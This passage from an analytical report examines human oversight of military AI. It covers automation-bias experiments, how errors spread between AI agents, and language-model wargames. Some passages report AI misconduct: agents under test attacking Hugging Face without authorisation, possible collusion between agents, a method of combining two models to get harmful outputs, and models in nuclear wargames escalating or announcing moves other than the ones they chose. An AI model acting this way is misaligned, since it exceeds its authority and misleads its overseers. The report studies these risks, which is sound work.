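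Laboratory studies of people supervising drones and automated cars can show which arrangements overload the supervisor, but the response times they measure are a poor guide to how many weapons one person can control. A driver taking over a car can see the road from inside it, while a weapons operator may be hundreds of kilometres away, relying on delayed information that an enemy is trying to falsify.

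### Soldiers and current decision-support systems

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the largest recent experimental study of military personnel. Its two experiments tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a detailed replica of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions, including its interface. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust software even when it is right. Many critics had expected the opposite. The aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

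This is direct evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It comes from a large sample of serving personnel using a realistic interface, and most earlier experiments had none of these features. But it does not show that a soldier would be equally sceptical on the fortieth target of a night shift, after 39 recommendations that all seemed correct. Participants may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching and because Israel's use of such systems in Gaza was highly controversial.

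Aversion can be dangerous too, depending on what the software recommends. If it correctly identifies a launcher and the crew refuses to fire, the launcher may escape and fire on the town. If it correctly warns that a lorry is civilian and the crew fires anyway, the crew kills civilians. The crew of the USS Vincennes similarly rejected a correct identification before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

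*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested both automation bias and aversion on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly obscured aircraft. In eight of the nine conditions, they then received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the ninth, they received no advice.

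Two of the researchers, Kahn and Horowitz, had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. In that survey, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident and become better calibrated as they learn more. To compare the respondents with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

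| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which people switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting a correct AI answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The fourth row matters most to a commander because it estimates how often people would follow a machine's wrong advice. The estimates adjust for age, sex, practice score, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. Cadets were less than half as likely as members of the public to follow wrong advice, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for the cadets is wide, from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

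Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they did not assign who received it. The public sample took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. It also got only 52 per cent right in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer when someone disagrees. Adjusting for practice scores makes this explanation less likely, but five rounds give only a rough measure of ability.

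The figures in the last row probably overstate aversion considerably. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which implies about 524 rounds with an AI, close to the 516 in the comparison. The comparison therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who then kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

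The AI was right in about half of the rounds, or some 258, and the 229 counted rejections would make up nearly nine in ten of those rounds. More plausibly, cadets often had the right answer from the start and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues do note that some people may have kept their answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI. Measuring aversion properly would require counting only the rounds in which the AI and the cadet disagreed. The Israeli finding does not depend on this count.

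Two features of the West Point test may have made it easier to resist wrong advice than it would be in a headquarters. First, the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a drone crew may see the word "launcher" on the screen before it has looked closely at the lorry. Second, the AI was wrong half the time. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Users of better software may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even if it makes fewer of them.

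The test also covers only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Omission is the more likely error for a human on the loop, who must notice unaided that a weapon is about to do something wrong. The cadets' results are therefore better evidence about how people approve proposals than about how they veto actions.

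### Training, explanations and warnings about reliability

Soldiers need to accept good advice and reject bad advice, so a remedy that raises or lowers their overall trust in software may not help. The West Point results suggest that training may help, but young people who choose West Point, pass its entrance requirements and score well at identifying aircraft may already differ from their civilian peers. A direct test would train a randomly chosen group of cadets and compare its errors with those of an untrained group.

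Another option is to train people to expect failures. Participants in the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis never experienced a breakdown during training, so the results describe people who were surprised by the failure. Armies can easily rehearse failures in an exercise, for example by having software mislabel a few known vehicles without telling the crews which ones.

In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced algorithm aversion. That helps if the software is right, but an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. If the software highlights a long, straight object and labels it "launch rail", the crew may stop wondering whether it is a crane. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were overly simple or mentally demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The designs that worked best made users check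 the answer for themselves.

Kahn and colleagues also studied the effect of a simple warning about reliability by describing some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested, while comparable members of the public responded almost the same way to both.

Cadets gained nothing by relying on the description "extensively tested", because the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was correct, and advice with that description was wrong as often as the rest. Kahn and colleagues still interpret the cadets' response as good calibration, because soldiers should trust a tested system more. In an army, such a description is useful only if the tests resembled the conditions in which soldiers use the system.

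The meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays of the automated process helped people recover from a breakdown, but it had too few experiments to rule out a benefit. Removing the recommendation, as Cummings and Guerlain did, prevents people from copying it but also loses the time the recommendation saved. That loss may be acceptable when a missile can circle for half an hour, but may not be when a ship has 50 seconds.

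### Supervisors above the supervisor

The students with the Tomahawk table and the West Point cadets each decided alone, at the tactical level. No battalion or theatre headquarters reviewed their choices, and nobody below them sent them a false report. Their errors therefore cannot show how well two echelons would do together.

Two officers' checks are rarely independent, so multiplying their error rates would be misleading. The second officer would usually know that the first had approved the strike, and might therefore check less carefully. The second might also check more carefully, knowing that the first had been in a hurry.

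Orders can also lead people to rely too much on software, even when they have no bias toward it themselves. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than it deserves, the mistake lies with the higher command that wrote them. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. One group could write the rules for using an aid and another could apply them under time pressure, while the researchers secretly make the aid less accurate. The time the first group took to change its rules would measure how quickly a higher echelon can correct a lower one.

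AI agents make such tests harder to design, because they can delegate work to other agents and change what they remember between sessions. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that this weakens operators' understanding of the system, leaves them less time to intervene and makes supervision more work. Their review does not establish how well people can supervise such systems, which would require experiments with human participants. Checking an agent's plan may be harder than checking an aircraft identification, which a cadet can do by looking at the wings and tail again. An officer who doubts the plan may first have to find out which of several agents supplied the doubtful fact.

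## Studies of errors passed between AI agents

When several AI agents prepare a plan, a doubtful fact may go through three or four of them before an officer reads it. Since 2025, researchers have measured what happens to mistakes as agents pass them along. The agents in these experiments mostly write software, answer questions or serve customers, so the results apply to military command only by analogy.

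### How a group of agents resembles a chain of command

In a common arrangement, a coordinating agent splits a goal into tasks, hands them to subordinate agents and combines their results. Engineers normally fix in advance how two pieces of software exchange data, but Richard and colleagues point out that one agent writes text while running and the next has to interpret it. Text sent down to subordinates works as orders and their replies work as reports, so errors can travel up, down and sideways, as they do between headquarters.

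Suppose one agent examines drone images and writes that a lorry is "probably a launcher, 70 per cent". A second agent summarises 40 such findings and leaves out the percentages. A third plans strikes from the summary, which doesn't show that any of the findings were uncertain. Richard and colleagues describe this as an error gaining authority from each agent that relays it.

They also warn of faults that appear only when the agents' work is combined. Three agents might separately plan the supplies, strikes and reconnaissance for one operation. Each plan could be sound by itself but assume a different location for the troops. Staff officers planning together would probably have noticed the mismatch as they talked.

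Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that groups of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, though some of these failures may be more common among agents. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify failures more broadly, into three types. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, they have different goals, as the automated systems of two opposing forces would. In collusion, they cooperate in a way that people do not want. Most of the experiments below concern miscoordination.

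### Where groups of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied traces, which are full records of what the agents in a group wrote and did during a task. They read 150 traces closely and identified 14 types of failure, which fall into three categories. They then assembled more than 1,600 traces from seven widely used systems, using a language model to help label them. The military examples are invented.

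| Category | What goes wrong | Comparable failure in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Tasks or roles are unclear, or an agent repeats steps or loses the earlier conversation | An order does not say which battalion guards the bridge |
| Misalignment between agents | Messages break down, aims conflict, or agents work from different versions of the situation | Two battalions use maps from different days |
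| Verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check is inadequate | The staff issues an order without comparing it with the commander's intent |

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, quote a figure of about 37 per cent for failures caused by misalignment between agents and call this the largest category, but system design accounts for more failures in Cemri and colleagues' own count. An army that improved only the messages between its agents would still have most of these failures.

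The mix also varies widely between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) compares three systems. Dividing the job badly, which is a coordinator's mistake, caused 34 per cent of failures in one system and none in the other two. The published percentages are consistent with samples of only 29, 19 and 39 failures, so the exact shares are unreliable, but a difference between a third and zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

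Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 failure types is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures that developers recorded on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into 65 types. Of the recorded failures, 63 per cent belong to types with no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list. A separate check of 50 individual failures put the figure at 78 per cent, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50.

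Such disagreements are common because a failed run may look normal. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and different language models may name different causes for the same failure. Counts that rely on a language model as judge are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest.

Counting failed runs also misses errors that don't make the group fail. *MASIF* (2026) looks for local errors in successful runs as well as failed ones. A headquarters has good reason to do the same, since a wrong entry that does no harm at first may later cause a strike.

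### When an error grows and when it fades

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) divides a group's error rate by that of a single agent to measure whether the group adds or removes errors. It reports ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. If one agent got 30 tasks in 100 wrong, a group with a ratio in that range would get 33 to 39 wrong. Groups with a checking step contained errors better than groups whose agents worked independently.

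*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes far larger factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for groups with a coordinator, apparently using a different measure. Groups in which someone checks for errors do better in both sets of figures, but the two sets give very different impressions of how much harm a group does.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also gives a simple model of why a coordinator helps. Let n agents each do one part of a job and get it wrong with probability p, and let the coordinator catch a share d of the errors. If one surviving error spoils the job, the chance of failure is

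1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

In the model, if five agents are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and nobody checks their work, the job fails 23 per cent of the time. If the coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the failure rate falls to 6 per cent. Both figures depend on the agents' errors being independent, which is doubtful if they all run on the same language model.

A coordinator can also spread errors, because every subordinate listens to it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error like an infection and measures how much of a group it reaches. In the early stage, the number of misled agents is multiplied in each round by roughly

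(1 − δ) + β × ρ(A)

Here β is how readily one agent adopts another's error, δ is the share of misled agents that recover in each round, and ρ(A) measures how closely the agents are connected. The error spreads if the result is above one and dies out if it is below one.

The way agents are connected can determine whether an error grows or fades. In an example with invented rates, β is 0.1, δ is 0.2 and messages go both ways. For a coordinator with nine subordinates, ρ(A) is 3, so the error grows by 10 per cent a round. If the same ten agents are in a line and each communicates only with its neighbours, ρ(A) is about 1.9, so the error slowly fades.

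The measured groups did worse than this. In the best fit for groups with a coordinator, the recovery rate was zero and the error eventually reached every agent. Errors spread quickly through the coordinator and built up more slowly in groups without one. The formula has no term for an outside source of information. Agents that could check a claim against a separate sensor might recover more often, as a commander can by listening in on his units' radio networks.

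One study found that a coordinator contains errors, and the other found that it spreads them. Both findings can hold if the effect depends on where the error starts. If one of nine subordinates misreads an image, the coordinator can compare its report with the other eight. But a coordinator that misreads the order passes the mistake to all nine subordinates in their instructions.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) supports this explanation. It estimates how each agent responds to faulty input and combines these responses along the path the messages take. The predicted spread depends on which agents are connected, where the error enters, and which agent's output the user reads. The tests cover ten kinds of knowledge and reasoning task. Richard and colleagues write that an error's growth depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. This is probably too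 simple if the point of entry also matters.

Letting agents criticise one another does not reliably stop errors from spreading. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that an agent may defer to another that is wrong, and that debate between agents does not consistently beat a simple vote. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews research in which pressure to agree silenced a minority that was right. It also describes agents working in sequence that grew confident because of earlier evidence nobody had checked. If five agents endorse a target after such a debate, an officer may have no more evidence than the first agent had.

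### Gains smaller than chance variation

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy show how easily chance could mislead an army that tries several arrangements of agents and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. They had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, handle 100 simulated customer-service tasks under different arrangements. Two of the arrangements worked the same way on the first attempt, because they differed only in a store of warnings about earlier failures, which was still empty or went unused.

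One of these two nevertheless solved ten more tasks than the other. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the whole test, both solved the same number. Another pair differed by 18 tasks, which looked statistically significant, but in the repeat the one that had been behind solved three more than the other.

The combined results for the two equivalent arrangements were compatible with a true difference anywhere from −2 to +12 percentage points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy looked at ten gains from better coordination published in eight papers, and seven were smaller than 12 points. Richard and colleagues cite this as evidence that the gains are smaller than the systems' own variation. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, however, call the comparison illustrative because the published studies used other models and tasks. They also found almost no chance variation in a small test with airline customers.

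Warnings about what had failed before did not measurably help. All three arrangements in the test solved 54 per cent of the tasks on the second attempt, whether or not agents received warnings. Agents without warnings solved a slightly larger share of the tasks that had failed the first time, but the results differed on too few tasks to rule out chance.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that reliably detecting a five-point improvement would take about 1,000 tasks, each run under both arrangements. No headquarters can hold 1,000 exercises, but it could run its agents on recorded or simulated cases. Studies of errors also need large samples, because in a test of only 100 tasks, the three to nine extra mistakes implied by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 could easily be due to chance.

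### The agent incident of July 2026

Agents might pass plans to each other as well as errors. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. OpenAI published a notice about the incident on 21 July.

The incident shows that agents can do something nobody authorised while their developer is testing them. This does not establish whether the idea passed from one agent to another. If the agents did work together, the case would be closer to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion than to miscoordination, because the problem would be what they cooperated to do.

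When many agents take the same unauthorised step, contagion is one possible cause. Agents built on similar models and given similar tasks may also arrive at the same idea separately, just as copies of one program can all mistake the same crane for a launcher. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to run the same test with and without contact between the agents. Nobody can calculate from a single incident how often agents would behave this way.

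It is even weaker evidence about military systems. The agents were taking a test of cyber skills, so they were much closer to carrying out an attack than agents that plan supplies would be. No officers had to approve each stage, and the agents controlled no weapons. Richard and colleagues treat the AI companies' incidents that month mainly as a sign that methods for testing such models are immature.

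### What carries over to a headquarters

A program can score a customer-service task at once because the right answer is known, but a headquarters may wait days to learn what a strike hit, or never find out. An error counted as caught in a laboratory might therefore survive in a campaign because no evidence contradicts it in time.

Most of the experiments also have no enemy. The mistakes are accidental or planted by researchers, whereas an opponent would look for the agent whose errors spread furthest. Richard and colleagues cite a result that suggests how much this could matter. In Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), an attacker combined two language models that each seemed safe. The models complied with less than 3 per cent of the harmful requests when attacked separately, but the attacker got harmful results 43 per cent of the time by using them together. However, the attacker chose the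 combination, so the experiment differs from a group of agents working under a coordinator.

Military reporting rules could reduce or increase the spread of errors. It would help to require every report to name its source and state how certain the information is, provided that each agent keeps those details when it summarises. A form with no place to record uncertainty would remove it at the first step. None of these experiments tests agents under such rules, although it would be fairly easy to run the same group with two different report forms and plant the same false sighting each time.

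Another difference is that agents in an alliance serve different countries. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share a coordinator and a workspace. Agents that serve different people and keep private information can fail in other ways, and an act that is loyal to one side may be a failure for the other. For example, one ally's agent may follow its orders by withholding a submarine's location from another ally's planning agent, and the joint plan may then send a ship to the wrong place.

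Newer models may make fewer mistakes than those in the experiments. They may also make different ones, since *MAESTRO* finds that each model has its own pattern of failure. An army that replaces the model in its agents would have to remeasure how errors spread.

In military terms, a coordinator and its subordinates correspond to at most two adjacent echelons. None of these studies follows an error from a tactical report through a campaign plan to a government's decision. They also measure in rounds and tasks, not minutes, so they cannot show whether a person would have time to stop an error before it reached the last agent. If a round takes ten seconds and an error takes six rounds to reach every agent, an officer has one minute to stop it, less than the 130 seconds the next headquarters needed in the missile example.

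## Wargames with human players and with language models

In a wargame, players control opposing forces or governments, and each side's decisions change the situation the other faces. Researchers can therefore trace how one side responds to the other's decision and how that response affects the side that made it, which most of the experiments on supervisors and AI agents do not allow. Human players have commanded automated forces in such games, and researchers now also have language models play governments.

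### What a game can show

A game can reveal a path to war that planners had overlooked. If the game escalates even though the players wanted to avoid it, the organisers can go back through the moves, find where the escalation began and ask the players what they were thinking.

A wargame cannot show how likely a path to escalation is. A single game that ends in escalation is compatible with almost any underlying rate, from about 3 per cent of such games to all of them. Further runs narrow the range, but they only measure how often these players escalate under these rules.

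In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory list reasons why human games are hard to treat as experiments. Players have different backgrounds, their mental state varies from day to day, and games give them a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not have. League and Dawson add that most of the wargames described as analytic that they have reviewed had too few control runs and did not adequately quantify statistical significance.

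A game designed for one level of war may also mislead when used to study another. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) accepts that simulated combat near Taiwan can reveal military problems. He warns against reusing these games to study deterrence or how to end a war, because political questions need different information from military ones.

### Human players with automated forces

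Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, used a wargame to explore how automation might affect a conventional crisis. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), they report that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation when people played the game. Others had argued that this could happen, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises their argument.

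The players gave their machines different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. Horowitz and colleagues had expected nuclear-armed states to consider a similar tactic, threatening to automate their launch procedures to coerce an opponent. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) give this idea some support. According to Payne's (2026) summary of them in *AI Arms and Influence*, nuclear threats backed by automation may be more credible because they leave humans less control.

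Suppose a theatre headquarters lets its drones fire without human approval to signal its resolve to a neighbouring state. This leaves people less time to intervene before each strike, at the moment when both governments most need time. The neighbour may not notice the signal, because nobody can see a software setting from across the border. If the headquarters later requires approval again, the neighbour's automated defences may not recognise the concession. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

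The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment. Of the games discussed here, it comes closest to showing a tactical act forcing a strategic decision, because the machines' speed changed the course of the conflict. But it is only one game, and RAND recommended playing more scenarios at the operational and strategic levels.

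*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a second RAND project, in which researchers adapted a commercial tabletop game of tactical combat between companies of US and opposing troops. They added remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles, and in a second experiment they added vehicles with AI that improved their picture of the battlefield. Since the researchers wrote the rules and combat statistics for these vehicles, the games can show how a company might use them, but not how well real ones would perform. The games also did not include strategic decisions by governments.

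Automating the game itself may affect the result too. In a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, the researchers behind an early language-model game cite a 2021 study in which heavily computerised wargames led to nuclear use more often. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, calls a similar 2021 claim by Emery a hypothesis. Emery's explanation is that abstract games hide the human consequences of a decision, so players feel its seriousness less.

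### The first games between language models

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had off-the-shelf language models play eight nations in simulated crises and scored how far the nations escalated over time. Several models tended to escalate. All the decisions were national, so the game covered only the strategic level.

In the same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. This game was also about national decisions. Without the human comparison group, researchers could not tell whether the models escalated more than people would in the same game.

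Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced. They are useful now mainly because later researchers took over parts of their design.

### Which targets models choose

In October 2025, Drinkall adapted Rivera and colleagues' software to study how language models choose targets. Six fictional nations, all played by one language model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could take three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on dual-use targets such as railways, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

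Drinkall ran the game 30 times with each of three models, ten times in each of three regions. He counted strikes on civilian targets, which appear to break the principle of distinction, the legal rule that an attacker must distinguish civilians from military objectives. He also counted strikes on dual-use targets, which can be lawful if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. To compare harm, he gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value based on three past attacks. The values ranged from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

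| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with at least one strike on a civilian target | about two thirds | about one third | about one sixth |
| Strikes on civilian targets per game | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value of these strikes, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

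The models differed more than the regions did. LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini-2.5, while the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. All three models' strikes became more harmful as the game went on. A headquarters that tested a planning model only on the first day of a simulated war would therefore underestimate how harmful the model's later proposals might be.

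Strikes on civilian targets were still a small share of all actions. Six nations with three actions in each of 14 turns can take 252 actions. If all were used, even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in at most about 1.4 per cent of them. At that rate, a system that made 4,320 proposals a day would propose about 60 such strikes, though nobody has shown that the rate would apply to a real planning system.

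Drinkall accepts that making 15 of the 30 options strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the casualty values are only good for comparing models. The study had no human players, so the results do not show whether officers would have chosen better under the same rules. Because one model played every nation, it also faced any habit of its own in its opponents, which may partly explain why harm grew.

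The game merges the strategic and tactical levels. A nation decides whether to fight and also picks which power station to hit, with no headquarters between the two decisions. Because each government orders its own tactical acts, none of them can surprise it, though they can still provoke another government.

### Nuclear crises between more recent models

Payne, who works at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

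In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, then announced a move in public and chose one in private. The two could differ. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a number for scoring, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, meaning attacks on the capital and population centres. Nuclear signals began at 125, and a tactical nuclear strike, which hits a military target, was 450. The models were given only descriptions of the options, not the numbers.

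| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Appearances in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Times it reached strategic nuclear war | 0 | 2, both after a random accident | 1 |
| Moves that matched what it had announced | 72% | 75% | 50% |

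At least one side reached 450 or more in 20 of the 21 games, which Payne reports as tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. The figure may overstate actual use, because two of the options above 450 are threats. It is also a poor measure of how often a model made such a choice. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study on an internet forum, even the most aggressive model chose 450 or more in no more than 11 per cent of its moves.

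The two percentages are compatible because an average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 8 per cent chance of reaching 450, about 92 per cent of games would contain at least one such move. Longer games would raise that share, making the models look more dangerous even if the way they decide stayed the same.

The lack of concessions is harder to explain away. No model chose any of the ladder's eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest move any model made, 45 times in all, was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis. The opponent stepped down only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level move, and 18 per cent after a move of 450 or more.

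### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would then win. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline (a game against itself counts as two appearances) and in all eight with one. Its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

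In one game where defeat meant the end of the regime, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but fought only conventionally. On turn 19, with one turn left, Gemini predicted another conventional move, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini had based its forecast on how GPT-5.2 behaved when there was plenty of time, and that behaviour changed when time ran out.

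The difference between one in six and eight in eight is unlikely to be chance, but the deadline may not be the cause. Payne used different scenarios for the two groups and acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the text. He told the models in one deadline scenario that success required "decisive nuclear action" and in another that "all options must be considered". Running the same scenario with and without the deadline would be a cleaner test.

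If the effect is real, a deadline that one level of command sets for another, such as a government's demand for a result by Friday, may change what a planning model recommends even if nothing else in the situation has changed. An army that tests such a model without time pressure could then conclude that it is restrained, even if it is not under a deadline.

### Accidents that came from below

Payne's models played only at the strategic level, and no separate player commanded a front or a missile battery. One rule represented everything that might go wrong at lower levels, whether a failed message, an unauthorised act or a technical fault. Whenever a side made a nuclear-level move, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a move one to three rungs higher.

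The side that had the accident learned that the escalation was unintended, but its opponent saw only the act. The leader of that side could explain the accident publicly. Some models considered exploiting it instead, because the opponent might now believe that they were willing to take wild risks. A lower-level failure thus forced a strategic decision on both governments, but Payne set the probability of accidents in advance, so the game cannot show how often real failures would lead to such decisions.

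If each nuclear-level move has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, a game in which each side makes ten such moves has an 88 per cent chance of at least one. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. The forum critique counts 46 accidents and objects that they always made a move more aggressive.

They also caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the rule raised both to all-out war. The games then ended, so neither side could explain or correct anything. Payne says clearly that only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately, but he also writes that GPT "proved willing" to go that far. The critique is right that the results do not support the second statement.

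### Whether the games rewarded escalation

In Payne's game, the side with the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A player that wanted to win therefore had good reason to escalate. Players also read in the scenarios that backing down would lose them allies or encourage other challengers, which added to the pressure.

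Payne answers the related objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave as they did. He argues that the models need some familiar setting to draw on what they know about strategy. Each model also kept its own style whichever state it played, and the three models behaved very differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, so the rules did not make escalation inevitable.

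This reply shows that the choice of model matters. But all three models played under the same rules, so we still cannot tell how much of the escalation they had in common came from those rules.

In League and Dawson's game, the models could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own aims. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

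League and Dawson suspect that the goal caused the escalation, not the model's disposition. Panda and Reddie, whose essay they discuss, look for the cause in the training data, which contain much more writing about coercion and nuclear deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the menu of actions, so either difference could explain its milder results.

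They propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of a model, varying the two features separately:

| | Players set their own aims | The game sets an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Players choose from a menu | Combination 1 | Combination 2 |
| Players write their own moves | Combination 3 | Combination 4 |

With 85 runs of each combination, 340 in all, researchers would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a feature that raises the escalation rate from 50 to 65 per cent. This would be a modest amount of work, and the interpretation of the earlier studies depends on the result.

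Even if League and Dawson are right, a military command still faces the risk. A headquarters that tells a planning agent to settle a border dispute on favourable terms has recreated their third version. The result would then be a warning about how commanders write orders for such agents, and replacing the model might not help.

### Turns, stakes and older models

All the language-model games described here in detail proceed in turns. Payne had both sides move simultaneously, so that they had to predict each other as leaders in a crisis do. But each turn still ends only when both have finished, so a model that decides in two seconds gains nothing over one that takes two minutes. Payne's deadline limits the number of decisions a player has left, not the time available for each. These games therefore cannot test tempo compression or a flash war.

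Nobody dies in a wargame, and a language model has no fear of dying. Payne suggests that human reluctance to use nuclear weapons may depend partly on horror at what they do, which a model might lack. He also raises the possibility that human restraint is weaker than it looks, because nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years and people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use.

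No past war between nuclear powers shows how players ought to behave near the top of the escalation ladder. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with human players, historical cases and mathematically optimal strategies, though none of these comparisons fully solves the problem. Historical cases are particularly difficult to use. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board. The models were apparently repeating history, which they could not do in a future crisis.

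A model's stated reasons for a move may not be the real ones. Payne made each model write an assessment and a forecast before it chose a move, and passed both to the next step, so the explanation at least came before the choice. Even so, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that it was losing because of its restraint, and then stayed restrained. An officer who reads a sensible explanation from such a system cannot assume that its next recommendation will follow from that explanation.

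Newer versions have since replaced the models Payne tested, as he expected. He sees some continuity between generations. His earlier study with Alloui-Cros (2025) covered almost 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, and in it older Gemini models were already ruthless and OpenAI's were cooperative. But GPT-5.2's behaviour swung between his two groups of games, which is a reason not to rely on such labels. Repeating a game a thousand times does not remove a model's bias, because every copy has the same one. An army would have to test the version it plans to use, with the kind of orders it would give.

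### A game for the whole chain

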